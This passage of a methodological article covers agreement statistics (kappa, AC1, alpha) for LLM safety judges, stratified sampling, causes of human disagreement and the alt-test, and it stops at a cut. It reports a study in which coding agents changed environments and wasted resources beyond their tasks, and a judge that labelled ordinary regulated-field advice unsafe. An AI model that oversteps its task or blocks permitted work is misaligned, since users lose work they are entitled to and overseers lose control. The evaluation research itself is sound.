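The AC1 column shows the usual remedy, which the statistician Kilem Gwet introduced in *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement. For yes/no labels, this is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two annotators' flagging rates. With more labels, it is the sum of q(1 − q) over the labels, divided by the number of labels minus one. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that this expected agreement can never exceed 0.5. AC2 adds weights for near misses on a severity scale.

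For yes/no labels, the expected agreement in Scott's pi is the chance that two labels drawn from the pool match, 1 − 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of labels that are "yes". AC1 instead uses the chance that they differ, 2q(1 − q). When each annotator flags 2% of responses, the expected agreement is about 96% for pi and 4% for AC1.

The argument for AC1 is that kappa attributes too much agreement to chance. Gwet's *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* says kappa can be "unduly low" when raters agree almost perfectly. *Measuring agreement among several raters* reports that Gwet attributes this to kappa using every label to calculate chance agreement. An annotator who reads 98 harmless responses and clears them is not guessing, so it seems wrong to treat nearly all of their matches with another annotator as luck.

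In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), nine raters, most of them psychiatrists, interviewed 67 patients to diagnose personality disorders. AC1 stayed close to the percentage of agreement however common the diagnosis was. The researchers, who included Gwet, counted this as a strength, but it is also the main objection to AC1. As a label becomes rare, AC1's expected agreement approaches 0, and the coefficient becomes little more than raw agreement. In one case in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, the raters agree on only one of the two labels, and kappa is negative while AC1 is very close to raw agreement.

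Choosing between judges by AC1 can favor one that misses all the harm. On the set with 20 harmful responses out of 1,000, the judge that catches 16 of them has an AC1 of 0.94, while a judge that never flags anything has an AC1 of 0.98. Kappa is 0.36 for the first judge and 0 for the second. Rao and Callison-Burch warn of the same problem with accuracy, which is 90% for a judge that never flags anything if 10% of items are positive. AC1 for that judge would be 0.89.

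The problem also occurs in real data. In Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, three small language models checked whether a medical chatbot's answers told patients to seek lab tests or a specialist, which few did. Llama and Qwen agreed on 96.22% of answers with a kappa of 0.000, while Olmo and Qwen agreed on 96.24% with a kappa of 0.375. All the published figures for this label fit if Llama never used it, Olmo gave it to 2.4% of answers and Qwen to 3.8%, including 1.2% that both Olmo and Qwen labelled. If so, AC1 would be 0.96 for both pairs, even though Olmo and Qwen gave the label to some of the same answers and Llama gave it to none.

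In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) recommend AC2 over alpha for lopsided ratings. They compared ratings by six language models with human ratings of a legal search system's results, on a scale from 1 to 4. Quadratically weighted AC2 was 0.03 to 0.21 higher than alpha for every model, but this does not show that AC2 is more accurate. The choice of coefficient did not affect which model came first, since GPT-4o led on all seven measures.

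AC1 is a reasonable measure of how often two annotators will match on typical responses, but a poor measure of whether they recognise the same harm, which is usually what a safety judge is for. Studies should not describe AC1 values with the verbal grades used for kappa, such as "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that values of the two coefficients are not comparable.

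### Six judges on advice and violence

Researchers at Canada's National Research Council and Singapore's IMDA, in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested judges on two kinds of content. The first consisted of 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as whether to give someone a credit card. The second consisted of 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o mini wrote all the responses, and six judges answered six yes/no questions about each. These are the results in English, where overlap is the raw agreement between judges:

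| Criterion | Advice: alpha | Advice: overlap | Violence: alpha | Violence: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | −0.04 | 74% | 0.60 | 92% |
| Helpful | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 | 90% |
| Refuses | 0.40 | 99.8% | 0.90 | 95% |
| Gives enough warnings | 0.13 | 82% | 0.52 | 81% |
| Explains its answer | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 | 77% |
| Culturally sensitive | 0.19 | 85% | 0.03 | 54% |

The researchers attribute the combination of high overlap and low alpha to label imbalance. Readers can check this by using alpha and overlap to estimate how common the rarer label was. Dividing the observed disagreement (1 − overlap) by (1 − alpha) gives the expected disagreement, which depends only on the label rates.

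For helpfulness, rarity alone explains the difference between 0.19 and 0.78. Overlap is the same for both kinds of content, but the rarer label made up only about 7% of the total for advice, compared with about 34% for violence.

Rarity doesn't explain why alpha for the safety labels was much lower for advice than for violence; the judges really did disagree more about advice. About 15% of the safety labels for advice were "unsafe", compared with only about 11% for violence, because GPT-4o mini refused most of the violence requests.

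For refusals, an alpha of 0.40 with 99.8% overlap implies that only three or four of about 1,800 labels were "refused". The researchers call this agreement moderate, but the score probably depends on one or two responses.

### One judge with a different policy

Much of the disagreement about advice came from Claude Haiku 4.5. It labelled most of the English advice unsafe, with the explanation that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. Averaged over all languages, it matched the other judges on only 45% of advice responses, while the other five averaged between 79% and 85%.

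A single dissenting judge can push a pooled coefficient below zero. Suppose one of six judges labels every response unsafe and the other five label every response safe. Each response has 15 pairs of labels, of which 10 match, so observed agreement is 0.667. Five sixths of all labels are "safe", so expected agreement is (5/6)² + (1/6)² = 0.722. Fleiss' kappa is (0.667 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722) = −0.2, although five of the judges agree perfectly. The actual alpha of −0.04 is consistent with a less extreme case of one judge disagreeing with the rest.

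Haiku may also have been following its instructions more closely than the others. One example of unsafe content in the judges' prompt was advice in regulated fields where bad guidance can do damage. The other judges either missed this example or judged the advice good enough. The study has no human labels to show which reading the researchers intended, so rewriting the definition would be a better next step than adding judges.

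The researchers also tested whether each judge agreed with itself. They translated every request and response into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite each advice response in ten ways. These are the results for the safety question, with alpha first and overlap in brackets:

| Judge | Advice, translated | Violence, translated | Advice, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
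| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 (87%) | 0.80 (95%) | 0.34 (78%) |
| GPT-4o mini | undefined (100%) | 0.50 (85%) | 0.13 (99%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 (80%) | 0.76 (94%) | 0.65 (85%) |
| Command A | 0.09 (99%) | 0.37 (95%) | 0.08 (98%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 (98%) | 0.79 (97%) | 0.49 (98%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 (99%) | 0.75 (95%) | 0.63 (98%) |

Haiku had the highest alpha on both tests with advice, even though its overlap was the lowest on one and second lowest on the other. Its disagreements therefore look more like a stable policy than random error. GPT-4o mini had perfect overlap on translated advice because it gave everything the same label. It was also judging its own responses.

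How consistent the judges were across translations depended on the question. Their alphas were between 0.86 and 0.99 for whether a response about violence was a refusal, but between 0.02 and 0.80 for cultural sensitivity.

Some changes of verdict between paraphrases aren't mistakes. The ten rewrites included a more enthusiastic endorsement, a more cautious one and a version cut to one or two sentences, and someone could reasonably consider cautious financial advice safer than enthusiastic advice. The translations are a fairer test, and they showed clear inconsistencies. Gemini labelled a one-sentence prediction of a woman's credit score safe in English, but unsafe in Hindi because it had no explanation or disclaimer. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict.

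Agreement between the judges on the safety of advice was no better in other languages, with alphas from −0.04 to −0.01. The published French and Farsi results for advice are identical on all six criteria, so one row is probably a copying error. For violence, alpha was 0.61 in French and 0.42 in Telugu, but overlap was slightly higher in Telugu (90.3% against 90.0%). Alpha was lower in Telugu because "unsafe" labels were rarer, at about 9% against 15% in French. That difference in labels could still be worrying, because the responses were translations of the same English text and the judges may have missed more harm in Telugu.

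### Coding agents that overstep

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, studied AI agents that write and edit software, and checked whether they did things nobody had asked for. Three people labelled 200 runs, and a majority vote decided each label. Three judges then read the same logs. The table gives raw agreement with the majority, followed by kappa:

| Judge | Read the wrong files | Failed the task | Changed the environment | Wasted resources |
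|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5%, 0.85 | 72.0%, 0.37 | 92.5%, −0.01 | 93.5%, −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0%, −0.01 | 70.5%, −0.03 | 74.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

Do and colleagues attribute the kappas near or below zero mainly to the rarity of violations. They don't publish the counts, but for the two rarest violations only one set of counts fits all the percentages and kappas:

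| Annotator | Changed the environment: runs flagged | Shared with people | Wasted resources: runs flagged | Shared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | – | 3 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51 | 0 | 105 | 2 |

Kappa is uninformative for Claude because violations are rare. If one of Claude's three environment flags had been on the run that people flagged, its kappa would have been 0.50 instead of −0.01. One or three violations in a sample are too few to prove that any judge is good at finding them.

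Rarity does not explain why DeepSeek flagged more than half the runs for wasting resources when people flagged three. It also does not explain the 85% agreement on reading the wrong files. People flagged about 29 runs for this, so a judge that flagged nothing would have scored 85.5%, slightly better than both Claude and DeepSeek. Claude and people disagreed on whether the agent failed the task in 63 runs, far too many for a few rare cases to explain.

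Do and colleagues chose Gemini as the judge for the whole benchmark because it had the best average agreement. They report that agents changed the environment unnecessarily in up to 53% of runs and wasted resources in up to 35%, depending on the agent and the task. Those figures come from Gemini's flags, but people confirmed none of its 24 flags for these two violations. Gemini's AC1 for wasted resources would be 0.93, which would not reveal this problem.

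The human annotators may have been wrong about some of these runs. Disagreements were concentrated in very long logs, where a person could easily miss something, and the guidelines told annotators not to flag ambiguous cases of wasted resources. Rechecking the 24 flagged runs would have taken little work and shown whether the judge or the annotators were right.

### Finding enough harm to measure

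The simplest remedy is to publish the four counts and the agreement on the harmful label. In the SWE-Misbehavior sample, Gemini's agreement on the harmful label would have been 0 for both rare violations, while its raw agreement was above 90%. Rarity still lowers agreement on the harmful label. For the judge at the start of this section, it falls from 0.86 when half the responses are harmful to 0.38 when 2% are. Only the share of harmful responses caught and the share of harmless ones cleared stay the same, and only if the harmful responses are equally hard to recognise in every set.

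Studies should report these figures separately for each type of harm, because pooling can hide poor agreement on a rare one. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a judge with a kappa of 0.9 on a criterion that applies to 80% of items and 0.2 on one that applies to 5%. They put the pooled kappa near 0.85, though it works out to 0.89 if the judge and the person flag at the same rates. The average of the two kappas is 0.55. For a team worried about the rare criterion, the relevant figure is 0.2.

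None of this helps if the sample contains only a few harmful responses. Suppose the judge from the first table processes 10,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful. It flags 650 and clears 9,350. A random sample of 500 would contain about 10 harmful responses. If people instead label 250 of the flagged responses and 250 of the cleared ones, they will find about 63 harmful responses. This is stratified sampling, in which researchers divide the responses into groups and sample a larger share of the groups where harm is more likely.

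The sample no longer has the real mix of responses, so kappa calculated directly from it would be about 0.24 instead of 0.36. Weighting each labelled response by the number of responses it represents corrects this. The weights here are 650/250 = 2.6 for a flagged response and 9,350/250 = 37.4 for a cleared one. On average, the weighted counts give the original 0.36, and the same weights can correct an estimate of how common harmful responses are.

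But this sample is much better at measuring false alarms than missed harm. The judge caught about 62 of the 63 harmful responses. The 250 cleared responses contain only one harmful response on average, and about a third of the time they contain none. The judge appears to catch 100%, 81% or 68% of harmful responses, depending on whether people find none, one or two among the cleared responses.

Researchers therefore need a way to find likely misses that doesn't depend on the judge they are testing. They could label more of the responses that the judge cleared but a second judge flagged, or that came from prompts that often produce harm. They could also add harmful responses from another dataset, measure the share the judge catches, and recalculate kappa at the real harm rate. The added responses must resemble the harmful ones that occur in use. A judge that catches 80% of blatant bomb-making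 instructions may catch a much smaller share of the subtle cases that make up most of the 2% of real responses that are harmful.

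## Why people disagree about harm, and the limit this sets for a judge

A judge can't match two people who disagree with each other. If they give the same yes/no label to 75% of responses, the judge must contradict one of them on each of the rest, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 87.5%. What to do about this limit depends on why the people disagree. There are four common causes, and each has its own check:

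| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | The same people label some responses twice | They contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other |
| Unclear instructions | New annotators use revised guidelines | They agree more than new annotators who use the old guidelines |
| More than one reasonable label | Annotators mark every label they find reasonable | Many of them mark both |
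| Different standards | Researchers compare agreement within and between groups | Agreement is higher within groups |

### Slips

A slip is a label that the annotator would change on a second look, for example because they clicked the wrong button or missed the last line of a long answer. Researchers can measure slips by giving annotators some of the same responses to label again a few weeks later, mixed with new ones.

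Suppose two people disagree on 25.5% of responses. If this is all due to random slips, with each person slipping on 15% of responses, then each will also contradict their own earlier labels on 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of responses when they label them again. If they contradict themselves on only 5%, the slip rate is about 2.6%, and slips explain only 5 points of the disagreement. The other roughly 20 points must have another cause.

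If each person rates a response only once, a mistake looks the same as a firm personal opinion. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly notes that, without repeated trials, an AI system's unusual result on one benchmark question can't be distinguished from random error.

Repeat labelling doesn't catch people who are consistently careless, since someone who marks everything "safe" without reading it never contradicts themselves. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) checked for such carelessness in *DICES Dataset* and removed 19 of the 123 people who had rated one set of chatbot conversations, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

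Judges need the repeat check too. *Rating Roulette* found that language models can give inconsistent scores when they rate the same text again. Taking the majority score over several runs reduces this kind of noise.

### Unclear instructions

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways instructions can fail. A task is ambiguous if it gives too little information to identify one interpretation, and vague if it doesn't make clear where to draw the line. The Wi-Fi example has both problems. It is vague because annotators need a rule on whether Response C's hint about the printed password counts as help. A response that breaks off after "Step 1" would be ambiguous, because no such rule can tell annotators what came next.

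To test whether the instructions cause disagreement, researchers can revise them and ask new annotators to label the same responses. A second new group should use the old instructions, because new annotators may be more careful than the original group. If agreement is 88% with the revised instructions and 75% with the old ones, the old wording caused about half of the disagreement.

Relabelling only the disputed responses saves money, but it makes any revision of the guidelines look successful. If each person slips on 15% of labels, two people will agree on 74.5% of those responses the second time, even if the guidelines haven't changed.

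A revision can also raise agreement by making the rule worse. If the guidelines say that only numbered steps count as harmful instructions, annotators will rarely disagree, but they will all label a bomb recipe written as a paragraph harmless.

### More than one reasonable label

Sometimes a careful annotator finds two labels defensible and has to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They compare the usual format, forced choice, with one in which annotators mark every label they consider reasonable, which for a yes/no question can be "harmful", "not harmful" or both. They call the marked labels a response set.

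Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the same paper, describe how a forced choice comes about. The annotator starts with the set of labels they would accept after careful thought. An error may then add or remove a label. Finally, if more than one label is left, the annotator picks one. As a formula,

forced choices = F × E × (careful response sets)

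where E contains the probability of each error and F the probability of picking each label from each set. The model assumes that both are the same for all annotators.

The last step can make a good judge look bad. Here are a group of people and two invented judges labelling one response, with no errors. For the judges, the percentages refer to repeated runs:

| | People | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|
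| Accept only "harmful" | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Accept only "not harmful" | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Accept both | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Pick "harmful" when both seem reasonable | 25% | 75% | – |
| Forced choice: "harmful" | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Accept "harmful" at all | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Judge P accepts the same labels as the people, but when in doubt it picks "harmful" and they usually pick "not harmful". Under forced choice, P's majority label is therefore wrong, and judge Q looks like a perfect match. The response sets show that P, not Q, matches the people.

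Researchers can't detect this mistake from forced choices alone, because many different mixtures of response sets produce the same 40%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without errors, researchers can recover the response sets only if the format has a separate option for each possible set. For a yes/no question, adding a third option, "both are reasonable", is enough. This option needs a narrow definition, because raters would also choose a general "cannot assess" when text is missing.

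In their simulations, one label per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three labels without it. Scores based on majority labels were unreliable when people and judges tended to choose opposite labels when unsure. Annotators' errors usually mattered less, because every judge is scored against the same faulty labels, so the ranking of the judges seldom changes.

### Five judges of toxic comments

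The earlier version also tests five commercial models on Civil Comments, a dataset of comments that people rated for toxicity. The raters had to pick one answer for each comment, and the usable data don't separate "not toxic" from "hard to say". The researchers therefore had to assume a value for β, the probability that someone who chose one of these two answers would also have accepted "toxic".

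They treated a comment as toxic if at least half of the people would accept that label. Then they measured how often each judge made the same decision as the people to allow or suppress a comment. These are the results for two of the judges:

| Assumed β | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

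The usual method, agreement with the majority label, chooses Sonnet at every value of β. The main result of the earlier version is that at β = 0.3, Sonnet scores 0.55, which is 34% lower than Mistral Small's 0.84. The published version covers eleven rating tasks and nine commercial models, and reports a largest loss of 31%.

The table also suggests that Mistral Small called nearly every comment toxic. Raising β can only change human labels from "not toxic" to "toxic". If Mistral Small's own decisions stayed the same, its rise from 0.06 to 1.00 means that about 94% of the human labels changed and that it had flagged all of those comments from the start. By the same reasoning, people would count at most about 6% of comments as toxic at β = 0, but about 80% at β = 0.3. Mistral Small may therefore have won because the assumption made most of the dataset count as toxic, not because the model was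 better at recognising toxic comments.

Guerdan and colleagues defend a β of 0.3 or more by pointing to the two judges that matched the human ratings best. When Mistral Small and Sonnet marked all reasonable labels, their β values were 0.44 and 0.32. But the other three judges had values between 0.04 and 0.11, and how models label comments is weak evidence of how people do. Collecting response sets from people for a sample of the comments would be much more convincing.

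Still, the choice of judge depends on β, and forced choices can't show what β is. Even raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the share of comments that counted as toxic.

### Different standards

Some people are consistently stricter than others. Researchers can check this for individuals by randomly splitting the responses in half and seeing whether the people who flag the most content in one half also flag the most in the other. For groups, they can compare agreement within groups with agreement between groups.

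If three people from one group all flag responses 1 to 5 out of ten, and three people from another group all flag only responses 1 and 2, agreement is 100% within each group and 70% between them. Random mistakes would lower both figures by about the same amount.

A gap can also arise by chance, so researchers should randomly reassign people to the groups many times and count how often the new groups show a gap at least as large. Six people can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even this perfect split would occur by chance one time in ten. A convincing comparison needs far more people than the two or three who usually label a safety dataset.

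Aroyo and colleagues built DICES for such comparisons. They started from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers, and took two samples:

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173 in the US and India | 123 in the US |
| Conversations per rater | A subset | All 350 |
| Safety criteria | 24 | 16 |
| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |

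Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and policy breaches. A "yes" to any question marked the conversation as unsafe. A trust and safety expert also gave each conversation in DICES-350 a gold label.

For DICES-350, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve groups, made by crossing three age groups with four racial or ethnic groups. The 104 raters who remained after the quality check were less balanced, since 49 of them were Gen Z. Of the 104, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

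The group that agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters had significantly higher inter-rater reliability than the other groups. Measured by plurality size (the share of raters who choose the most popular answer), White raters agreed significantly more than the other groups and multiracial raters significantly less. A third measure, based on how evenly the answers are spread, gave the same result as plurality size.

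Such a conflict can arise if the reliability score corrects for chance, as these scores normally do, because the correction lowers the score of a group that rarely flags anything. Each group's label rates would show whether this explains the DICES result.

There was less reason to expect the multiracial raters to agree, because "multiracial" covers people with very different backgrounds. Their low plurality size is not due to the size of their group, because small groups score higher by chance. If everyone answered yes or no by tossing a coin, the more popular answer would get 61% of the votes on average among 13 people and 58% among 25.

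These measures only describe agreement within each group. White raters could agree closely with one another and still have the same standard as everybody else. To show that standards differ, researchers need to compare how the groups rated the same conversations, which is possible in DICES-350 because every rater rated every conversation. Aroyo and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Goyal and colleagues, which found significant differences in toxicity ratings between African American or LGBTQ raters and raters who belonged to neither group.

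### The highest score a judge can reach

If slips are the only cause of disagreement, we can calculate the human ceiling, the highest score a judge could reach against human labels. Suppose half of the responses are harmful, and each person labels both harmful and harmless responses correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors.

Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is 50%, so their kappa is (0.745 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.49. A perfect judge agrees with one person whenever that person is right, which is 85% of the time, so its kappa with that person is (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70.

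A majority of three people is right if at least two of them are, with probability 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.939. A perfect judge therefore scores 0.88 against the majority. The same calculation for other cases gives these kappas:

| Compared with | Perfect judge | Judge that is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Majority of three | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Majority of five | 0.95 | 0.66 |

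In this model, kappa between two annotators who are right with probabilities a and b is (2a − 1)(2b − 1). For two equally accurate people, it is (2a − 1)². For a perfect judge and one person, it is 2a − 1, so the ceiling for a judge scored against one person is the square root of the kappa between two people. If a judge's kappa with one person is 0.45 and the ceiling is 0.70, then 2b − 1 is 0.45/0.70 = 0.64, and the judge is right about 82% of the time.

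When researchers compare a person with a judge, they must leave that person's own vote out of the majority. Otherwise, a judge outside a three-person panel would look much worse than an equally accurate panel member. The judge would have a kappa of 0.61 with the majority, while the panel member would have 0.745.

The highest score a judge can reach is lower when harm is rare. If 10% of responses are harmful and people are still right 85% of the time on both harmful and harmless responses, a perfect judge scores only 0.46 against one person and 0.72 against the majority vote of three people.

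The product rule still works for phi when labels are unbalanced, provided the errors are independent. The phi between two people equals a perfect judge's phi with one multiplied by its phi with the other. In the Wi-Fi study, the two people had a phi of 0.686, so the geometric mean of a perfect judge's two scores would be √0.686 = 0.83. Based on the published counts, the actual judge had a phi of 0.82 with the first person and 0.69 with the second, for a geometric mean of 0.75. By this standard, the judge was good but had some room to improve.

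However, a judge that copied the first person's labels, mistakes included, would score 1.00 and 0.686, whose geometric mean is also 0.83. The calculation therefore can't distinguish this judge from one that is always right. The calculation also assumes that each response has one correct label. If the two people had different thresholds for harm, as seems likely, 0.83 doesn't measure how well a judge could recognise harm.

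### Shared mistakes

People who make the same mistakes agree with one another more. Suppose that 10% of responses mislead everybody, for instance because they describe something dangerous in a calm, neutral tone. People label all of these wrongly but get 94.4% of the others right, so each person is still right 85% of the time. The table shows how this changes kappa, and adds a judge that makes the shared mistakes but no others:

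| Pair | Independent errors | Shared errors on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Perfect judge and one person | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Perfect judge and majority of three | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Judge with the shared errors and one person | – | 0.90 |
| Judge with the shared errors and majority of three | – | 0.98 |

The perfect judge now agrees with a person less than two people agree with each other. A researcher who used the square-root rule would calculate a ceiling of √0.81 = 0.90 and reject the perfect judge because it reaches only 0.70. The judge that makes the shared mistakes reaches 0.90, although it is wrong about one response in ten.

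Larger panels don't correct these shared errors. If the errors were independent, a perfect judge's kappa against the majority would approach 1 as the panel grew. Instead, it can't rise above 0.80, because the majority is always wrong about the same tenth of the responses. Shared errors are therefore worse than equally frequent random errors, which a researcher can notice from a lower agreement score and reduce by collecting more labels. Shared errors raise the agreement score, and more labels from the same kind of annotator only make the wrong answers look more certain.

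A judge can easily repeat such errors, because it may have learned from labels by similar annotators or its prompt may contain the same flawed guidelines. Researchers normally send only disputed responses to an expert, who therefore never sees the mistakes that everyone shares. They should also have an expert check a random sample of the responses on which the annotators and the judge all agreed. The expert should apply the intended policy without seeing the existing labels, or the check may repeat the mistake.

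### Averaging disagreement or keeping it

Many researchers treat disagreement as noise and use a majority vote to remove it. This is right for slips, where using five people raises the ceiling from 0.70 to 0.95. The vote also produces a single label, which is convenient for training a filter.

Aroyo and colleagues take the opposite view, describing differences between raters as diversity and arguing that a model's real-world performance may depend on them. They recorded every rater's answers, and the large number of ratings lets other researchers test what a smaller panel would have concluded. Most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. If 40% of all raters consider a conversation unsafe, a majority of a random panel of three will still label it unsafe 35% of the time.

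When raters hold different standards, a larger panel makes the outcome less random but may not make it fairer. If 70% of the raters come from a lenient group and 30% from a strict one, the majority will pass every response the groups disagree about. Adding more raters from the same mix makes this more certain, and the gold labels won't show that 30% of the raters objected.

Keeping every label also causes problems. Careless ratings look like real differences of opinion unless someone checks for them, and Aroyo and colleagues themselves removed about 15% of the raters in DICES-350. A filter also has to either block a response or let it through, however divided people are. The distribution of labels at least lets a developer make that decision openly. A children's service might block anything that at least 20% of people find harmful, while a research tool might block only what at least 50%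 do.

It makes sense to average out raters' slips, rewrite unclear instructions, and keep the other two kinds of disagreement. But most safety datasets have no repeat labels, no response sets and too few raters to compare groups, so their users can't tell which kind they have. Keeping the individual labels is then safer than discarding them, because a researcher can always calculate a majority later but can't recover the votes from it.

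The individual votes also allow a better test of a judge. If everyone gives the same label to 80 of 100 responses and people split 60 to 40 on the other 20, a judge that always gives the more popular label matches a randomly chosen person 92% of the time. No judge that gives one fixed label per response can do better. This ceiling is the average share of people who choose the most popular label for a response, and it can be calculated without deciding which labels are correct.

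Suppose two judges each contradict the majority on ten responses, so both score 90% against the majority labels. If one judge's ten are all responses that divided the raters, it still matches a random person 90% of the time. If the other judge's ten all had unanimous verdicts, it matches a random person only 82% of the time. Researchers can make the same comparison for each group of raters separately. In the ten-response example, a judge that copies the stricter group matches that group's members on every response and the other group's members on 70%.

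## Cut-offs and tests for replacing annotators with a judge

Researchers often describe an agreement score with a word. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the study of replies to users with signs of psychosis, gives the usual scale in a footnote. A kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect". The study's two human raters had a kappa of 0.80, at the top of the "substantial" band, but the paper calls their agreement "almost perfect" in one paragraph and "substantial" in another.

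### Where the cut-offs come from

The biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch introduced these names for ranges of kappa in 1977, while discussing an example in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. They wanted the names to be consistent and admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. They offered no evidence that labels with a kappa of 0.61 are good enough for any particular purpose.

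Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter, and he proposed them for deciding whether human labels could support a finding, not whether a machine could take over the labelling. His 1980 textbook on content analysis describes a policy from an earlier study of television violence. The researchers reported on a variable if its reliability was above 0.80, and drew only tentative conclusions if it was between 0.67 (later 0.667) and 0.80. These cut-offs were a policy rather than an experimental result, and Krippendorff later wrote that the right level depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion are.

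Neither set of numbers keeps its meaning when the data change. Suppose two people each label 95% of harmful responses and 95% of harmless ones correctly, with independent errors:

| Harmful responses | Kappa between the two people | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | Almost perfect |
| 10% | 0.61 | Substantial |
| 5% | 0.45 | Moderate |
| 2% | 0.25 | Fair |

The people are equally careful in every row. The band also depends on the scale and the coefficient. Agreement on the 100 severity ratings discussed earlier was "moderate" by unweighted kappa (0.44) and "substantial" by quadratically weighted kappa (0.74). In the earlier example where two annotators each flagged two items and shared one flag, kappa was 0.49, or "moderate", and AC1 was 0.98, which would be "almost perfect" if these labels applied to AC1.

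### The case for a fixed bar

A fixed cut-off still has advantages. A team can choose it before seeing any results, and it needs only two annotators. It also guards against human labels that are mostly noise. A comparison with people can miss this problem, because a judge may match such labels as well as another person would and still be useless. With balanced labels and independent errors, an alpha of 0.20 between people means that each of them is wrong about 28% of the time. Labels this noisy would fail Krippendorff's rule, whoever supplied them.

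But a cut-off tempts researchers to adjust the data until they meet it. For instance, Steigerwald and Albrecht passed 0.667 only after dropping the subject lines their assessors disagreed on. A cut-off is more useful if the team names the coefficient in advance, keeps the difficult items, and requires the lower end of the confidence interval to pass, not just the score.

Even then, a fixed cut-off can't show whether a judge is worse than the people it would replace. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) argue in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that no universal threshold exists for that decision. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed their test against crowd workers on a task with 16 possible labels, even though it matched the majority label on only 39% of items. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items when choosing the better of two conversations, but failed. That second task had few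 items and usually only two experts on each, so the failure is weak evidence against GPT-4o.

### The alt-test

The test that Calderon and colleagues propose, called the alt-test, compares the judge with each human annotator in turn. It needs at least two annotators, and they recommend three or more. For yes/no labels, it works like this:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out.
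2. Count the items on which the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, and those on which the person's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's percentage is higher than the person's minus an allowance, ε (epsilon).
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

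The allowance accounts for a judge being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.20 for experts. Suppose that judge B matches the remaining people better than the left-out person does on 8 of 100 responses, worse on 12 and equally well on 80. The judge therefore does at least as well as the person on 88 responses, and the person does at least as well as the judge on 92. Judge B doesn't win with an allowance of 0.10 (p = 0.09), but does with an allowance of 0.20 (p < 0.001).

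With the same labels, a judge can therefore fail if the annotators are crowd workers and pass if they are experts. The allowance is larger for experts because they cost more, so replacing them saves more. In safety work, though, teams usually hire experts because mistakes have serious consequences, which is a reason for a smaller allowance. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that researchers can justify, including by the consequences of mistakes. In their experiments, nearly every model failed on every dataset with an allowance below 0.05, and nearly every model passed with one above 0.30.

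They tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompt, but the results varied within a dataset. In one dataset, people had assessed chatbot replies to LGBTQ teenagers on ten aspects of emotional support. All six models passed on sensitivity, only one or two passed on each of five other aspects, and none passed on the remaining four.

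### A judge that passes without flagging anything

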